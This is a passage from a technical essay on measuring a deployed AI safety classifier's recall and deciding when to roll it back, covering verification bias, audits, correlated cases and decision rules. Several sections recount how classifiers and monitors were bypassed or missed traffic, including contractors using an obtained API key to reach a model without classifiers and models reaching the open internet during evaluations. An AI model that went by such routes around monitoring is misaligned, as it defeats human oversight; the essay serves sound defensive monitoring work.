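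The running example understates the false rollback rate, because 20 is the smallest count at which the rule allows two misses. If the weekly count instead follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, the standard model for the number of independent rare events, most weeks have between 11 and 29 positives, and 47% have fewer than 20. The false rollback rate averaged over these counts is about 15% a week, twice the earlier figure, or nearly eight false rollbacks a year. However, the rule also leaves a classifier with 85% recall in service less often, in 30% of weeks instead of 40%.

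A common fix is to make no decision in weeks with fewer than a minimum number of positives. A minimum of ten would remove the weeks in which a single miss triggers a rollback, but with a mean of 20 positives a week, only about one week in 200 has fewer than ten, so the false rollback rate would hardly change. A minimum of 20 reduces false rollbacks from nearly eight a year to about three, but the team skips almost half of all weeks, and the average wait for a rollback when recall is 85% rises from 1.4 weeks to 2.7. A total failure in a skipped week would also go unnoticed until the next week with enough positives.

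A cleaner rule is to carry positives over until there are 20 and then decide. Every decision has the error rates in the 20-positive row, and only the time between decisions varies.

### Waiting for a second bad week

Another fix is to require two or three bad weeks in a row. If weeks are independent, the probability that two given weeks are both bad is the square of the probability for one. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) does this calculation for a factory chart, where a probability of 0.27% per point becomes about seven in a million for two consecutive points. In the running example, 7.5% becomes 0.57%.

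The average wait for k bad weeks in a row, each with probability f, is

(1 − f^k) / ((1 − f) × f^k)

The next table compares three such rules, counting from the first week at the given true recall. It also includes a rule that fires after two bad weeks out of the last three, and one that applies a lower cut-off to a single week. The count is again fixed at 20.

| Rule: roll back after | Average weeks to a false rollback (95%) | Average weeks to a rollback at 85% | At 80% | At 50% |
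|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week under 18 | 13 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Two weeks in a row under 18 | 189 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Two of the last three weeks under 18 | 104 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Three weeks in a row under 18 | 2,514 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| One week under 16 | 389 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Requiring two bad weeks in a row cuts the chance of a false rollback within a year from 98% to 24%. Requiring three nearly eliminates false rollbacks, but a classifier at 85% recall then stays in service for nine weeks on average, with a 41% chance of still being there after eight. At that recall, version B misses about three of the 20 confirmed positives each week instead of one. Because of the longer wait, the two-week rule lets through about six more confirmed harmful requests than the original rule, and the three-week rule about 15 more, plus any that reviewers never find.

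The wait is long because one good week resets the count. At 85%, 40% of weeks are good, so three bad weeks in a row take a long time to appear. Google advises against this kind of condition for its alerts. Its example alert requires ten minutes of continuous trouble, so a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets it off. Google also objects that the waiting time is the same for a total outage as for a slight excess of errors. In the last column of the table, the rule likewise keeps a classifier that has lost half its recall in service for two or three weeks.

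The two-of-three rule allows one good week, so it is somewhat faster but causes more false rollbacks. Lowering the cut-off to 16 causes fewer false rollbacks than either of the two-week rules. It is about as fast as they are at 80% and reacts to a collapse in the first week, but it is slower at 85%. This fits the literature on control charts. *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) summarises the general finding that rules that look at one point are good at detecting large shifts, and rules about runs of points improve the detection of small ones.

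Adding a second trigger for slow declines to the weekly rule raises the number of false alarms, since either trigger can cause one. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules* reports that adding the Western Electric run rules to a standard Shewhart chart reduces the average number of points before a false alarm on a stable process from 370.4 to 94.75.

All of these calculations assume that weeks are independent. If reviewers misread a policy and wrongly label harmless requests as misses, they may do so for several weeks, and a second bad week then adds little evidence. The factory in the 2025 paper illustrates the risk of relying on this assumption. Signals from two consecutive points appeared on both days charted, despite a calculated false-alarm rate of seven in a million, and the paper concludes that classical charts would have stopped production far too often.

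### Ten categories, ten chances to be wrong

Operators often track recall separately for categories such as malware, weapons and self-harm. Suppose the team has ten categories with 20 confirmed positives in each every week, and rolls version B back if recall in any category falls below 90%. If true recall is 95% in every category, each has a 92.45% chance of staying at or above the threshold in a given week. The chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.9245^10, or 54% a week. Version B would be rolled back by the end of the second week about four times out of five.

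The false rollback rate rises to 64% a week (1 − 0.95^20) if the ten categories share the original 20 positives, two in each. Any miss is then a breach, so the rule triggers a rollback unless version B catches all 20.

With 20 positives in each category, the team could lower the cut-off to 16 and reduce the overall false-alarm rate to 2.5% a week. But a category whose recall had fallen to 85% would then pass 83% of the time.

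Google suggests combining related small services into a larger group for monitoring, with the drawback that the complete failure of one member may not register. If the ten categories have two positives each and version B stops catching one category altogether, the pooled figure stays at 90% as long as version B catches the other 18 positives. This happens in 40% of weeks if its true recall on them is 95%. The original rule, applied to the pooled count, therefore responds to the loss of a whole category of harm much as it does to a general decline to 85%. Combining works best for categories that are likely to fail together, for instance because the same model handles them with the same score threshold.

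### What the weekly figure is good for

The weekly figure works far better when recall collapses. If true recall falls to 50%, version B has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 18 or more of 20. At 60% the chance is 0.4%, and at 70% it is 3.5%. A bad deployment, such as one with the wrong model file or too high a score threshold, can easily cause a drop this large. The rule is almost certain to detect such a failure in its first week, so statistical refinements would improve it little, and everyone on the team can check a weekly count by hand.

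The single-week rule with a cut-off of 16 keeps nearly all of this advantage. It has a 99.4% chance of detecting a collapse to 50% recall in the first week, and if recall is still 95%, it causes a false rollback about once every seven and a half years. The team can also act before the week ends, as soon as version B has missed five of the week's 20 positives, because it can then no longer catch 16. At 50% recall, the fifth miss comes on average with the tenth positive, about three and a half days into the week.

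## How are the misses found, and what if most are not?

Every error rate so far holds only if reviewers are as likely to find a miss as a catch. In practice catches are much easier to find, because the classifier has blocked them, while the misses are unlabelled among the messages it let through. If reviewers overlook enough misses, the weekly rule can fail to detect even a sudden collapse in recall, which is the change it should detect best. Suppose version B's true recall falls to 50%, so that it catches 19 of 38 harmful requests. If reviewers confirm all 19 catches but find only one of the 19 misses, measured weekly recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and version B stays in service.

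### Where the known positives come from

In the invented week with two million messages, the team could not read the 1,999,600 that the classifier let through. A second automatic check won't necessarily find the misses among them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a cheap first classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more accurate and more expensive one. This saves money and avoids needless refusals, because the second classifier can correct the first one's false alarms. But it can't find the first one's misses, since it never receives the exchanges that the first one let through.

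Operators therefore need other ways to find misses. The safeguards plan Anthropic published in 2025 includes offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence alongside its real-time classifiers. Different sources of known positives bias the recall figure in different directions.

| Source | What reviewers tend to get from it | Effect on the recall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | Only catches | Too high (100% if there is no other source) |
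| Reports from users and outsiders | Mostly misses, since a blocked request seldom leads to a complaint | Too low if used alone |
| Investigations that start from a flag | Catches, plus other requests from the same account | Usually too high |
| Red-team cases | Attacks designed to get through, or attacks like those in the training data | Either direction |
| A second classifier run on passed messages | Misses that the second classifier recognises | Too high if both have the same blind spots |
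| Random audit of passed messages | Very few positives, but a fair sample of the misses | Very imprecise |

Most teams will pool several of these sources, so the weekly figure depends partly on how much work goes into each. Even with the same classifier, recall appears to rise if the team assigns another person to review blocked messages, and appears to fall if it opens a channel for outside reports.

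The advantage of red-team cases is that the operator wrote or commissioned the attacks and so knows every miss. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts, based on a year of red-teaming with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, to train and test a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It identified 94.8% of the harmful queries and labelled the rest as benign, with no false positives. (The match with OpenAI's 94.8% for biology is a coincidence.) Training and test prompts from the same source tend to resemble each other, so recall on requests from real attackers could well be lower.

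A second classifier can check far more messages than people can, but it only measures recall against the conversations it flags itself. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment identifies 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Neither percentage includes conversations that both systems miss. Suppose the larger classifier flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and the self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. If the other 200 are hard for both systems and the self-assessment catches only 40 of them, its true recall is 66%.

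### Verification bias

Medical researchers encountered the same problem with screening tests. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients who test positive and for few who test negative. A study that includes only biopsied patients leaves out most of the cases the test missed and overstates the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall). This error is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes set out a standard way to correct for it in their 1983 paper, *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*.

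To apply this to a classifier, let r be true recall, a the probability that reviewers confirm a catch, and b the probability that they find a miss. The recall figure will then tend towards

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

Only the ratio of b to a matters. The table shows the true recall that would produce a 95% figure for different values of that ratio.

| Chance of finding a miss, relative to a catch | True recall behind a figure of 95% |
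|---|---|
| Equal | 95% |
| One half | 90% |
| One quarter | 83% |
| One tenth | 66% |
| One nineteenth | 50% |
| One hundredth | 16% |

More weeks of data would not help. They would narrow the confidence interval, but around the wrong value.

Even a constant bias matters when the team mainly wants to know whether recall has changed, because it shrinks the measured changes. If reviewers are a tenth as likely to find a miss as a catch, a fall in true recall from 66% to 50% lowers the expected figure only from 95% to 91%, which is still above the team's threshold.

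The bias is also unlikely to stay constant. If the reviewers improve and find twice as many of the misses, the expected recall figure drops from 95% to about 90.5%. With 20 positives, the chance of a rollback rises from 7.5% to about 30% a week, although the classifier has not changed. If the team stopped looking for misses, the figure would rise and rollbacks would become less likely.

Begg and Greenes' correction estimates the share of patients with the disease separately for those who test positive and those who test negative, then applies each share to everyone with that result. It assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the decision to verify does not depend on whether the patient has the disease. User reports clearly violate the equivalent assumption for classifiers, because people report messages that look harmful. A random audit of passed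 messages satisfies it by design.

### What a random audit can establish

Audits have a different weakness. Misses are so rare that reviewers seldom find any. On a smaller service, the classifier might catch 19 positives in a week and let 100,000 messages through. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of those messages and find no misses, they will estimate that there were zero misses and that recall was 100%.

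By the rule of three, however, up to about 3 in 1,000 passed messages could be misses. That would mean 300 misses among the 100,000 and a recall of 19 / (19 + 300), or 6%. On the running example's service, which has nearly two million passed messages, the same audit result would allow for about 6,000 misses and a recall of 0.3%.

If the reviewers find a single miss, estimated recall falls from 100% to 16%. Each audited message represents 100 passed ones, so one miss in the sample implies about 100 in total, and estimated recall is 19/119. The audit cannot produce any estimate between 16% and 100%. The weighting is easy to forget, and a team that counted the miss only once would report 19/20, or 95%.

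To show that the classifier caught at least 90% of the week's positives, the reviewers would have to read about 63,000 of the 100,000 passed messages without finding a miss, and the result would apply only to that week. They must rule out three or more misses, since 19 out of 22 is only 86%. If there were exactly three, an audit of a fraction f of the passed messages would overlook them all with probability (1 − f)³, which is 5% when f is 63%.

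For a particular service, 300 misses may be implausibly many, because about one message in 300 would then be harmful. But in that case the argument against a very low recall rests mainly on a belief about how rare harmful messages are, and the audit adds little. Such beliefs are often based on counts of positives already found, which leave out the undiscovered misses. Even 20 misses among the 100,000 messages would put recall at 49%, and an audit of 1,000 messages would find none of them about four times out of five.

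*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) analyses the same problem for document searches, such as those in lawsuits where one side must hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection. Retrieved documents correspond to blocked messages, and unretrieved documents to passed messages. In one scenario, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. The 100,000 documents it does not retrieve include another 3,000 relevant ones, so true recall is 25%. An assessor estimates recall by reading 100 random documents from each group.

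The assessor's estimate averages 31%, which is too high even though both samples are random, because recall is a ratio. The unretrieved sample contains three relevant documents on average, which gives an estimate near 25%. If it contains only one, the estimate doubles to about 50%, and if it contains none, the estimate is 100%. Samples with more relevant documents than expected lower the estimate by much less, so the errors do not cancel.

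Webber warns that small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall, and that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to sample less. In his scenario, a sample of 100 unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, and so suggests perfect recall, about 5% of the time. With a sample of 20, this happens 54% of the time. A rollback rule creates the same incentive for the team that runs the classifier, since a smaller audit is less likely to find misses.

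Webber's remedy is to report an interval. He found that the normal approximation then in use often produced intervals that missed true recall too frequently. The method he recommends starts from a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group, given the samples. A computer draws many pairs of numbers from these distributions, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For the audit of 1,000 messages with no misses, this range runs from about 7% to 100%, so the team can see that the audit has hardly constrained recall.

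Random sampling works much better when positives are common. In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) wanted to monitor deployed classifiers that sort Yahoo email into categories such as travel and invoices. In their mock example, human editors label 5,000 random emails and find 246 positives, of which the classifier caught 138. Recall is 56.1%, plus or minus 6.2 points, which is already too imprecise for their target of 5 points. About one email in 20 is positive here. If only one in 100,000 were, the editors would have to read about 25 million messages to find as many positives, which is all the traffic in the running example for 12 weeks. Sampling suspicious messages more heavily reduces the work, but the team still has to learn something about the rest.

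### Wrong labels and late ones

A language model can judge all 100,000 passed messages, which people could not do every week. But if it wrongly flags even 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will add about 100 false misses to the count. With 19 catches and one real miss, measured recall would then be 19/120, or about 16%, when true recall is 95%.

Human reviewers with the same error rate would cause problems in the smaller audit too. They would wrongly flag at least one of 1,000 harmless messages about 63% of the time, and because of the weighting, a single invented miss lowers estimated recall to 16%. Business Today reports a 1% false positive rate for Claude's self-assessment, which would produce about 1,000 invented misses in 100,000 harmless messages. That rate is reasonable for choosing conversations to investigate, which is what Anthropic uses the system for, but too high to treat the flags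 as confirmed misses. Having a person check each flag would remove many of the invented ones.

Reviewers can also wrongly count blocked benign messages as catches. In the week with two million messages, the classifier blocked 381 benign messages. If reviewers marked 5% of them as harmful, they would add about 19 false catches. A classifier that caught ten harmful messages and missed ten would then seem to have caught 29 out of 39, so its measured recall would be 74% instead of 50%.

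Misses also take longer to confirm than catches. A blocked message can go straight to a reviewer, while the team may find a miss only when someone complains or an investigator reads an account's history. Suppose version B catches 18 requests in a week and misses four that the team will eventually learn about. If the team knows of only one miss by the end of the week, recall is 18/19, or 94.7%, and version B stays. Once the team confirms the other three, recall for the same week is 18/22, or 81.8%, well below the threshold.

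Late labels can also cause misses to be attributed to the wrong version. If outside reports typically take three weeks to arrive, most of the misses reported in version B's first two weeks will have been made by version A. A team that counts positives by the date they were confirmed would attribute those misses to version B, and could restore version A because of version A's mistakes. Counting by the date of the request avoids this, but each week's figure then stays provisional until the late reports arrive.

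The delay can be much longer than three weeks. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Although these were not misses by a safety classifier, finding them also meant searching an enormous archive for a few bad cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not noticing the problem until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

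### Twenty cases from four campaigns

The same outside partner built all four of those evaluations, so they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones. Harmful requests often come in groups too. One person may try twenty variations of a request, and investigators who find one will look for the others. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) refers in its case studies to "Generative Threat Groups", the company's internal labels for actors it has observed abusing AI.

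Suppose the week's 20 positives come from four campaigns with five requests each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same campaign is 0.5. If the classifier catches one request in a campaign, it is more likely to catch the others. The earlier correction for Anthropic's 10,000 jailbreak examples used a divisor that statisticians call the *design effect*. Here it is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 positives carry about as much information as 20/3, or roughly seven, independent ones. Even a perfect score on seven independent positives would put the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall at only 65%.

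The rollback rule also produces both kinds of error more often. This calculation assumes that each campaign has its own catch probability, drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean is true recall and whose spread gives a correlation of 0.5.

| | 20 independent positives | Four campaigns of five |
|---|---|---|
| False rollback per week at 95% | 7.5% | 17% |
| Stays in service per week at 85% | 40% | 50% |

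False rollbacks are more common because one campaign that gets past the classifier can produce the three misses that trigger the rule. A degraded classifier also passes more often, because some weeks happen to contain only campaigns it handles well.

A team will seldom know how correlated the outcomes within a campaign are, but it can count the campaigns. For 20 requests from four campaigns, the effective sample size would be four if all requests in a campaign had the same outcome (a correlation of 1), and 20 if the outcomes were independent. Reporting "19 out of 20, from four campaigns" is therefore much more informative than reporting "95%".

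### When the requests change and the classifier doesn't

True recall is an average over the requests people currently send. Suppose the classifier catches 98% of plainly worded harmful requests and 70% of disguised ones. If 10% of positives are disguised, true recall is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

If the disguised share grows to 30%, recall drops to 89.6%, which is below the floor. Someone checking the classifier's software would find no fault, because its recall on each type of request hasn't changed. The drop is still real, since more harmful requests are getting through.

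The mix of *confirmed* positives can also change when the actual mix does not. If investigators spend a week on one group that disguises its requests, that week's sample will contain too many disguised requests, and recall will appear to fall. When the team goes back to reviewing mostly plain requests, the figure will rise again. A breakdown by type of request would show this, although with 20 positives some types would have only one or two cases.

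The mix also matters because the main model refuses some harmful requests on its own. Karne (2026) tested seven monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* and found that their catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on requests the model would refuse as on requests it would answer. Suppose the model would refuse 12 of the week's 20 positives and answer the other eight. If version B of the classifier catches all 12 and six of the eight, its weekly recall is 18 out of 20 and it just passes, but its recall is 75% on the requests where a miss would lead to an answer.

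### Traffic that never reached the classifier

In the cases so far, the classifier could check every message. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case, disclosed in August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where some messages never reached the classifier. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

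The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging for all traffic that carried it. Anthropic wrote that the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Recall measured on covered traffic cannot reveal a gap like this. The classifier would not have caught a harmful request on one of these platforms, and without a log entry the request would not have counted as a miss. Auditors would have overlooked it too, even with a random sample, if they drew that sample from the classifier's own logs. If a classifier covers a share c of all positives and catches a share r of those it covers, overall recall is c × r. In the running example, if 10% of positives bypassed version B and it caught 95% of the rest, overall recall would be 85.5%, while the weekly figure would still be around 95%.

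After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had written on the platforms during the affected period to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

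That result is reassuring, but verification bias affects the review too. According to The Next Web, staff chose what to read from Claude Sonnet 5's flags and from red-teaming exercises, so they had little chance of finding a harmful conversation with a contractor if the model missed it. Estimating how many it missed would require a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag, and would be as difficult as any other audit for rare cases.

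Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. The same platforms had already had one in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for direct access to its models. They had used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers. thezvi comments that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route that avoided them and needed no jailbreak. A team can look for such routes by comparing the number of messages its main model answered, according to billing or server records, with the number its classifier scored.

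## What should a rule do when the data settle nothing?

Suppose the team has solved its labelling problems, and the 20 positives it confirms each week are a fair sample. In most weeks, 20 positives are still too few to show whether version B's true recall is above or below the 90% floor, yet the team's rule counts 18 catches as a pass and 17 as a failure. A better rule needs a deliberate default for inconclusive weeks, and there are two opposite defaults to choose from.

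### Alarm rules and clearance rules

An *alarm rule* rolls back the classifier only when the data show that true recall is below the 90% floor. Its null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it, is that true recall is at least 90%. A *clearance rule* lets the classifier keep running only when the data show that true recall is above the floor, so its null hypothesis is that true recall is 90% or lower. The alarm rule guards against false rollbacks by treating version B as sound by default, while the clearance rule guards against missed degradation by requiring evidence that version B is sound.

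Lu explains how to run both tests with one-sided confidence bounds. The alarm fires if the upper bound on recall is below 90%, and the classifier is clear if the lower bound is above 90%.

With 20 positives and 95% confidence, the alarm fires when the classifier catches 15 or fewer. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 90% would do that badly in 4.3% of weeks. It would catch 16 or fewer in 13.3% of weeks, which is too often for 16 catches to show with 95% confidence that recall is below 90%. This alarm is the same as the earlier rule of rolling back below 16 catches. It almost never causes a false rollback at 95% recall, but it detects a fall to 80% in only 37% of weeks.

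No weekly result can satisfy the clearance rule. A classifier with 90% recall catches all 20 cases in 12.2% of weeks, so even a perfect week doesn't prove that recall is above the floor. If the team applied this rule every week, it would remove version B after the first week whatever the result, and version A would fail the same test.

Every result from 16 to 20 is therefore inconclusive. Such results occur in 99.7% of weeks if true recall is 95%, and still in 63% of weeks if it is 80%.

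Lu suggests a lower confidence level, such as 80%, as one way to reject inferior products more often. With one-sided 80% bounds, the alarm would fire at 16 catches or fewer and detect a fall to 80% recall in 59% of weeks. A week with no misses would also be enough to clear the classifier. But a classifier exactly at the floor would set off the alarm in 13% of weeks and pass the clearance test in 12%, so the team would often get a definite answer that the data don't support.

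### Where the burden of proof belongs

The case for an alarm rule is that version B has already passed its pre-launch tests and most weeks are probably healthy. Rolling it back without evidence would lose whatever improvement led the team to deploy it. But the fewer positives the team confirms, the harder it is for the rule to fire. With five confirmed positives, it fires only if version B misses at least three, and with one it can't fire at all, so a team could avoid ever rolling back by no longer looking for positives.

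A clearance rule gives the team the opposite incentive, because it has to find positives to keep its classifier in service. The rule also makes sense when missing a degradation would do much more damage than rolling back unnecessarily.

Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the new product for a similar reason. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, covers trials that compare a new drug with an established one, usually because it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. The aim is to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin M, fixed in advance. If C is the effect of the established drug and T that of the new one, the hypotheses are

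Null: C − T ≥ M

Alternative: C − T < M

The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below the margin M. In one of the FDA's illustrations, the two drugs do equally well in the trial, but the interval extends past the margin, so the trial has not demonstrated non-inferiority. Version B's 19 catches out of 20 are a similar result, because the interval extends far below the floor.

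In another illustration, the new drug passes even though the whole interval shows that it is worse than the established one. Similarly, a classifier validated at 95% recall could clear a 90% floor with a true recall of 92%. Clearance means that the classifier is good enough by the standard the team set when it chose the floor.

The FDA says it is cautious because a mistake would mean falsely concluding that a drug works. Groundwater clean-up rules follow the same logic. According to ITRC, a coalition led by US state environmental regulators, groundwater at a site in corrective action is presumed contaminated until there is sufficient evidence that it is not. A low average alone isn't enough, because the upper confidence limit on the contamination must be below the legal criterion.

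A team could likewise make the presumption depend on the circumstances. It might use an alarm rule in ordinary weeks but require clearance before restoring a version it rolled back for a known fault.

The medical comparison also shows a weakness of clearance rules. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) stresses *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. A badly run trial makes two drugs look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false success in a non-inferiority trial, but not in a trial meant to prove one drug better.

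For a classifier, the equivalent failure is verification bias. If reviewers overlook enough misses, a weak classifier passes a clearance test as often as a good one. A team with a clearance rule therefore has to show that its reviewers can find misses. It could, for example, mix known harmful requests into the messages the classifier let through and count how many the reviewers spot.

### How many positives clearance takes

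A plan that allows no misses is the quickest. A classifier exactly at the floor must have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

0.9^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

The team therefore needs 29 positives, and the classifier must catch all of them. For a 95% floor, the team needs 59. At the stricter 2.5% level that the FDA and EMA use, it needs 36 for a 90% floor.

To allow up to m misses, the team finds the smallest number of positives for which the binomial probability of m or fewer misses, at 90% recall, is 5% or less. The team needs 46 positives to allow one miss and 61 to allow two.

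| Confirmed positives | Misses allowed | Time at 20 a week | Chance of passing if true recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 1.5 weeks | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 2.3 weeks | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 3.1 weeks | 41% |
| 180 | 11 | 9 weeks | 81% |

The last column shows the problem with short plans. The 29-case plan rarely passes a bad classifier, but it also rejects a classifier at its validated recall of 95% more than three times out of four. Even at 99% recall, a classifier would fail about a quarter of the time. The team also has to choose a plan in advance. If it starts with 29 cases, then extends to 46 after one miss and to 61 after a second, a classifier at the floor gets three chances to pass, and the error rate rises above 5%.

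The bottom row comes from asking for *power* as well, which is the probability that a good classifier passes. Suppose the team wants 80% power at a true recall of 95%. Let p₀ be the floor and p₁ the recall of the good classifier. The observed share of catches has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n it is roughly normally distributed. If a classifier at the floor is to pass only 5% of the time, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations above p₀:

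cut-off = p₀ + 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If the good classifier is to pass 80% of the time, the same cut-off must be 0.842 standard deviations below p₁:

cut-off = p₁ − 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.95, the numerator is 0.4935 + 0.1835 = 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 183 positives. The exact binomial calculation gives a similar figure, with 180 positives and up to 11 misses meeting both conditions. At 20 positives a week, collecting enough data for one decision takes nine weeks.

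The number of positives needed depends mostly on the gap between p₀ and p₁, because the formula squares it. With a floor of 85%, about 60 positives, or three weeks of data, would be enough. A team that can't wait nine weeks might therefore ask whether it needs to tell 95% from 90%.

Lu also gives a formula for the precision of an estimate, n ≥ z²p(1 − p)/δ², where δ is half the width of the interval, and it is easy to use that one here by mistake. For 95% recall, plus or minus five points, it requires only 73 positives. But the lower limit then reaches 90% only if the observed share is at least 95%, and if true recall is 95%, chance will put the observed share below that about half the time. So 73 positives are enough to estimate recall to within five points, but too few to decide reliably whether it is five points lower.

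### Three outcomes instead of two

Medical statisticians have long accepted "inconclusive" as an outcome. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* describes the traditional approach, in which a new treatment is superior if the whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero and inferior if it is all below zero, and the result is inconclusive if the interval straddles zero. The team can read the confidence interval for recall the same way, with the floor in place of zero. It rolls back if the alarm rule fires, keeps version B if the clearance rule is satisfied, and does something else if neither rule is met.

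| Confirmed positives | Below the floor | Inconclusive | Above the floor | Alarm if true recall is 80% | Clearance if true recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer caught | 16 to 20 | never | 37% | 0% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 85 to 95 | 96 or more | 87% | 44% |
| 180 | 154 or fewer | 155 to 168 | 169 or more | 98% | 81% |

With 100 positives, 95 catches narrowly fail to clear the floor. With 20, the middle column contains almost every result the team will see while version B is healthy. Whatever the team does in inconclusive weeks will therefore be its normal practice, so it has to be something the team can sustain almost every week.

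### Weighing the two mistakes

Confidence levels such as 95% don't reflect what the mistakes cost. If the team is willing to put numbers on them, it can calculate which action is cheaper even when the data prove nothing. Let P be the probability that true recall is below the floor, L the cost of leaving a weak classifier in place until the next decision, and R the cost of a needless rollback. The team should roll back when

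P × L > R

This version counts R for every rollback, which is reasonable if the work and disruption are the same whether or not version B was sound. If R applies only when version B was sound, the right-hand side becomes (1 − P) × R, and the rule favors rolling back somewhat sooner. The rule also assumes that version A would do better, which the team has to check separately.

After 19 catches out of 20, P was 36% with a uniform prior, so a rollback is worthwhile if L is at least 2.7 times R. The table gives this break-even ratio for other results and for the prior that gave the pre-launch tests a tenth of their weight.

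| Caught out of 20 | Break-even L/R, uniform prior | Break-even L/R, tests at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 19 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

So a team that considers a weak classifier ten times as bad as a needless rollback should roll back after 19 out of 20 with either prior, and even after a perfect week with the uniform prior. This odd result follows from the inputs, because a team that weighs the two errors this way and has so little confidence in its tests had no good reason to deploy version B. With the tests at full weight, P after 19 out of 20 is 0.5%, and L would have to be about 200 times R to justify a rollback.

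A team that finds it hard to put values on L and R can use the table to find the ratio its cut-off already implies. The original rule keeps version B at 18 catches and removes it at 17, which, with the one-tenth prior, makes sense only if L is between 1.6 and 2.5 times R. The alarm rule keeps version B even at 16, which implies a ratio below 1.3. A ratio that low could be about right for a classifier that blocks spam, but it is hard to defend for one that blocks help with biological weapons, unless the team has far more confidence in its pre-launch tests than this prior reflects.

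L also depends on how long the team waits, because a weak classifier lets extra harmful requests through every week. If the next decision is nine weeks away, L is nine times as high as it would be with weekly decisions. Deciding more often therefore lowers L, although each decision is based on less evidence.

### Who sets the costs

Statistics can't determine L and R. A needless rollback mostly hurts the operator and its ordinary users, while misses can harm people who have never used the service. An operator that sets both by itself therefore has an incentive to set L too low.

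Anthropic has made one such judgement in public. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". In August 2026, after retraining the classifier, it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model in its tests. The more precise classifier could guard against the same harm while blocking fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic's estimate of that harm hadn't necessarily changed.

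Governments can also impose their own judgment of how serious a safeguard failure is. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and its own tests indicated that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, by which time users had been without either model for more than two weeks.

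This is a reason to write down L and R before launch and have someone outside the product team review them. The numbers will be rough, but the break-even table shows how precise they need to be. After 18 catches, any L more than 2.5 times R leads to a rollback with either prior, so it wouldn't matter whether the true ratio is 10 or 100.

### Responses short of a rollback

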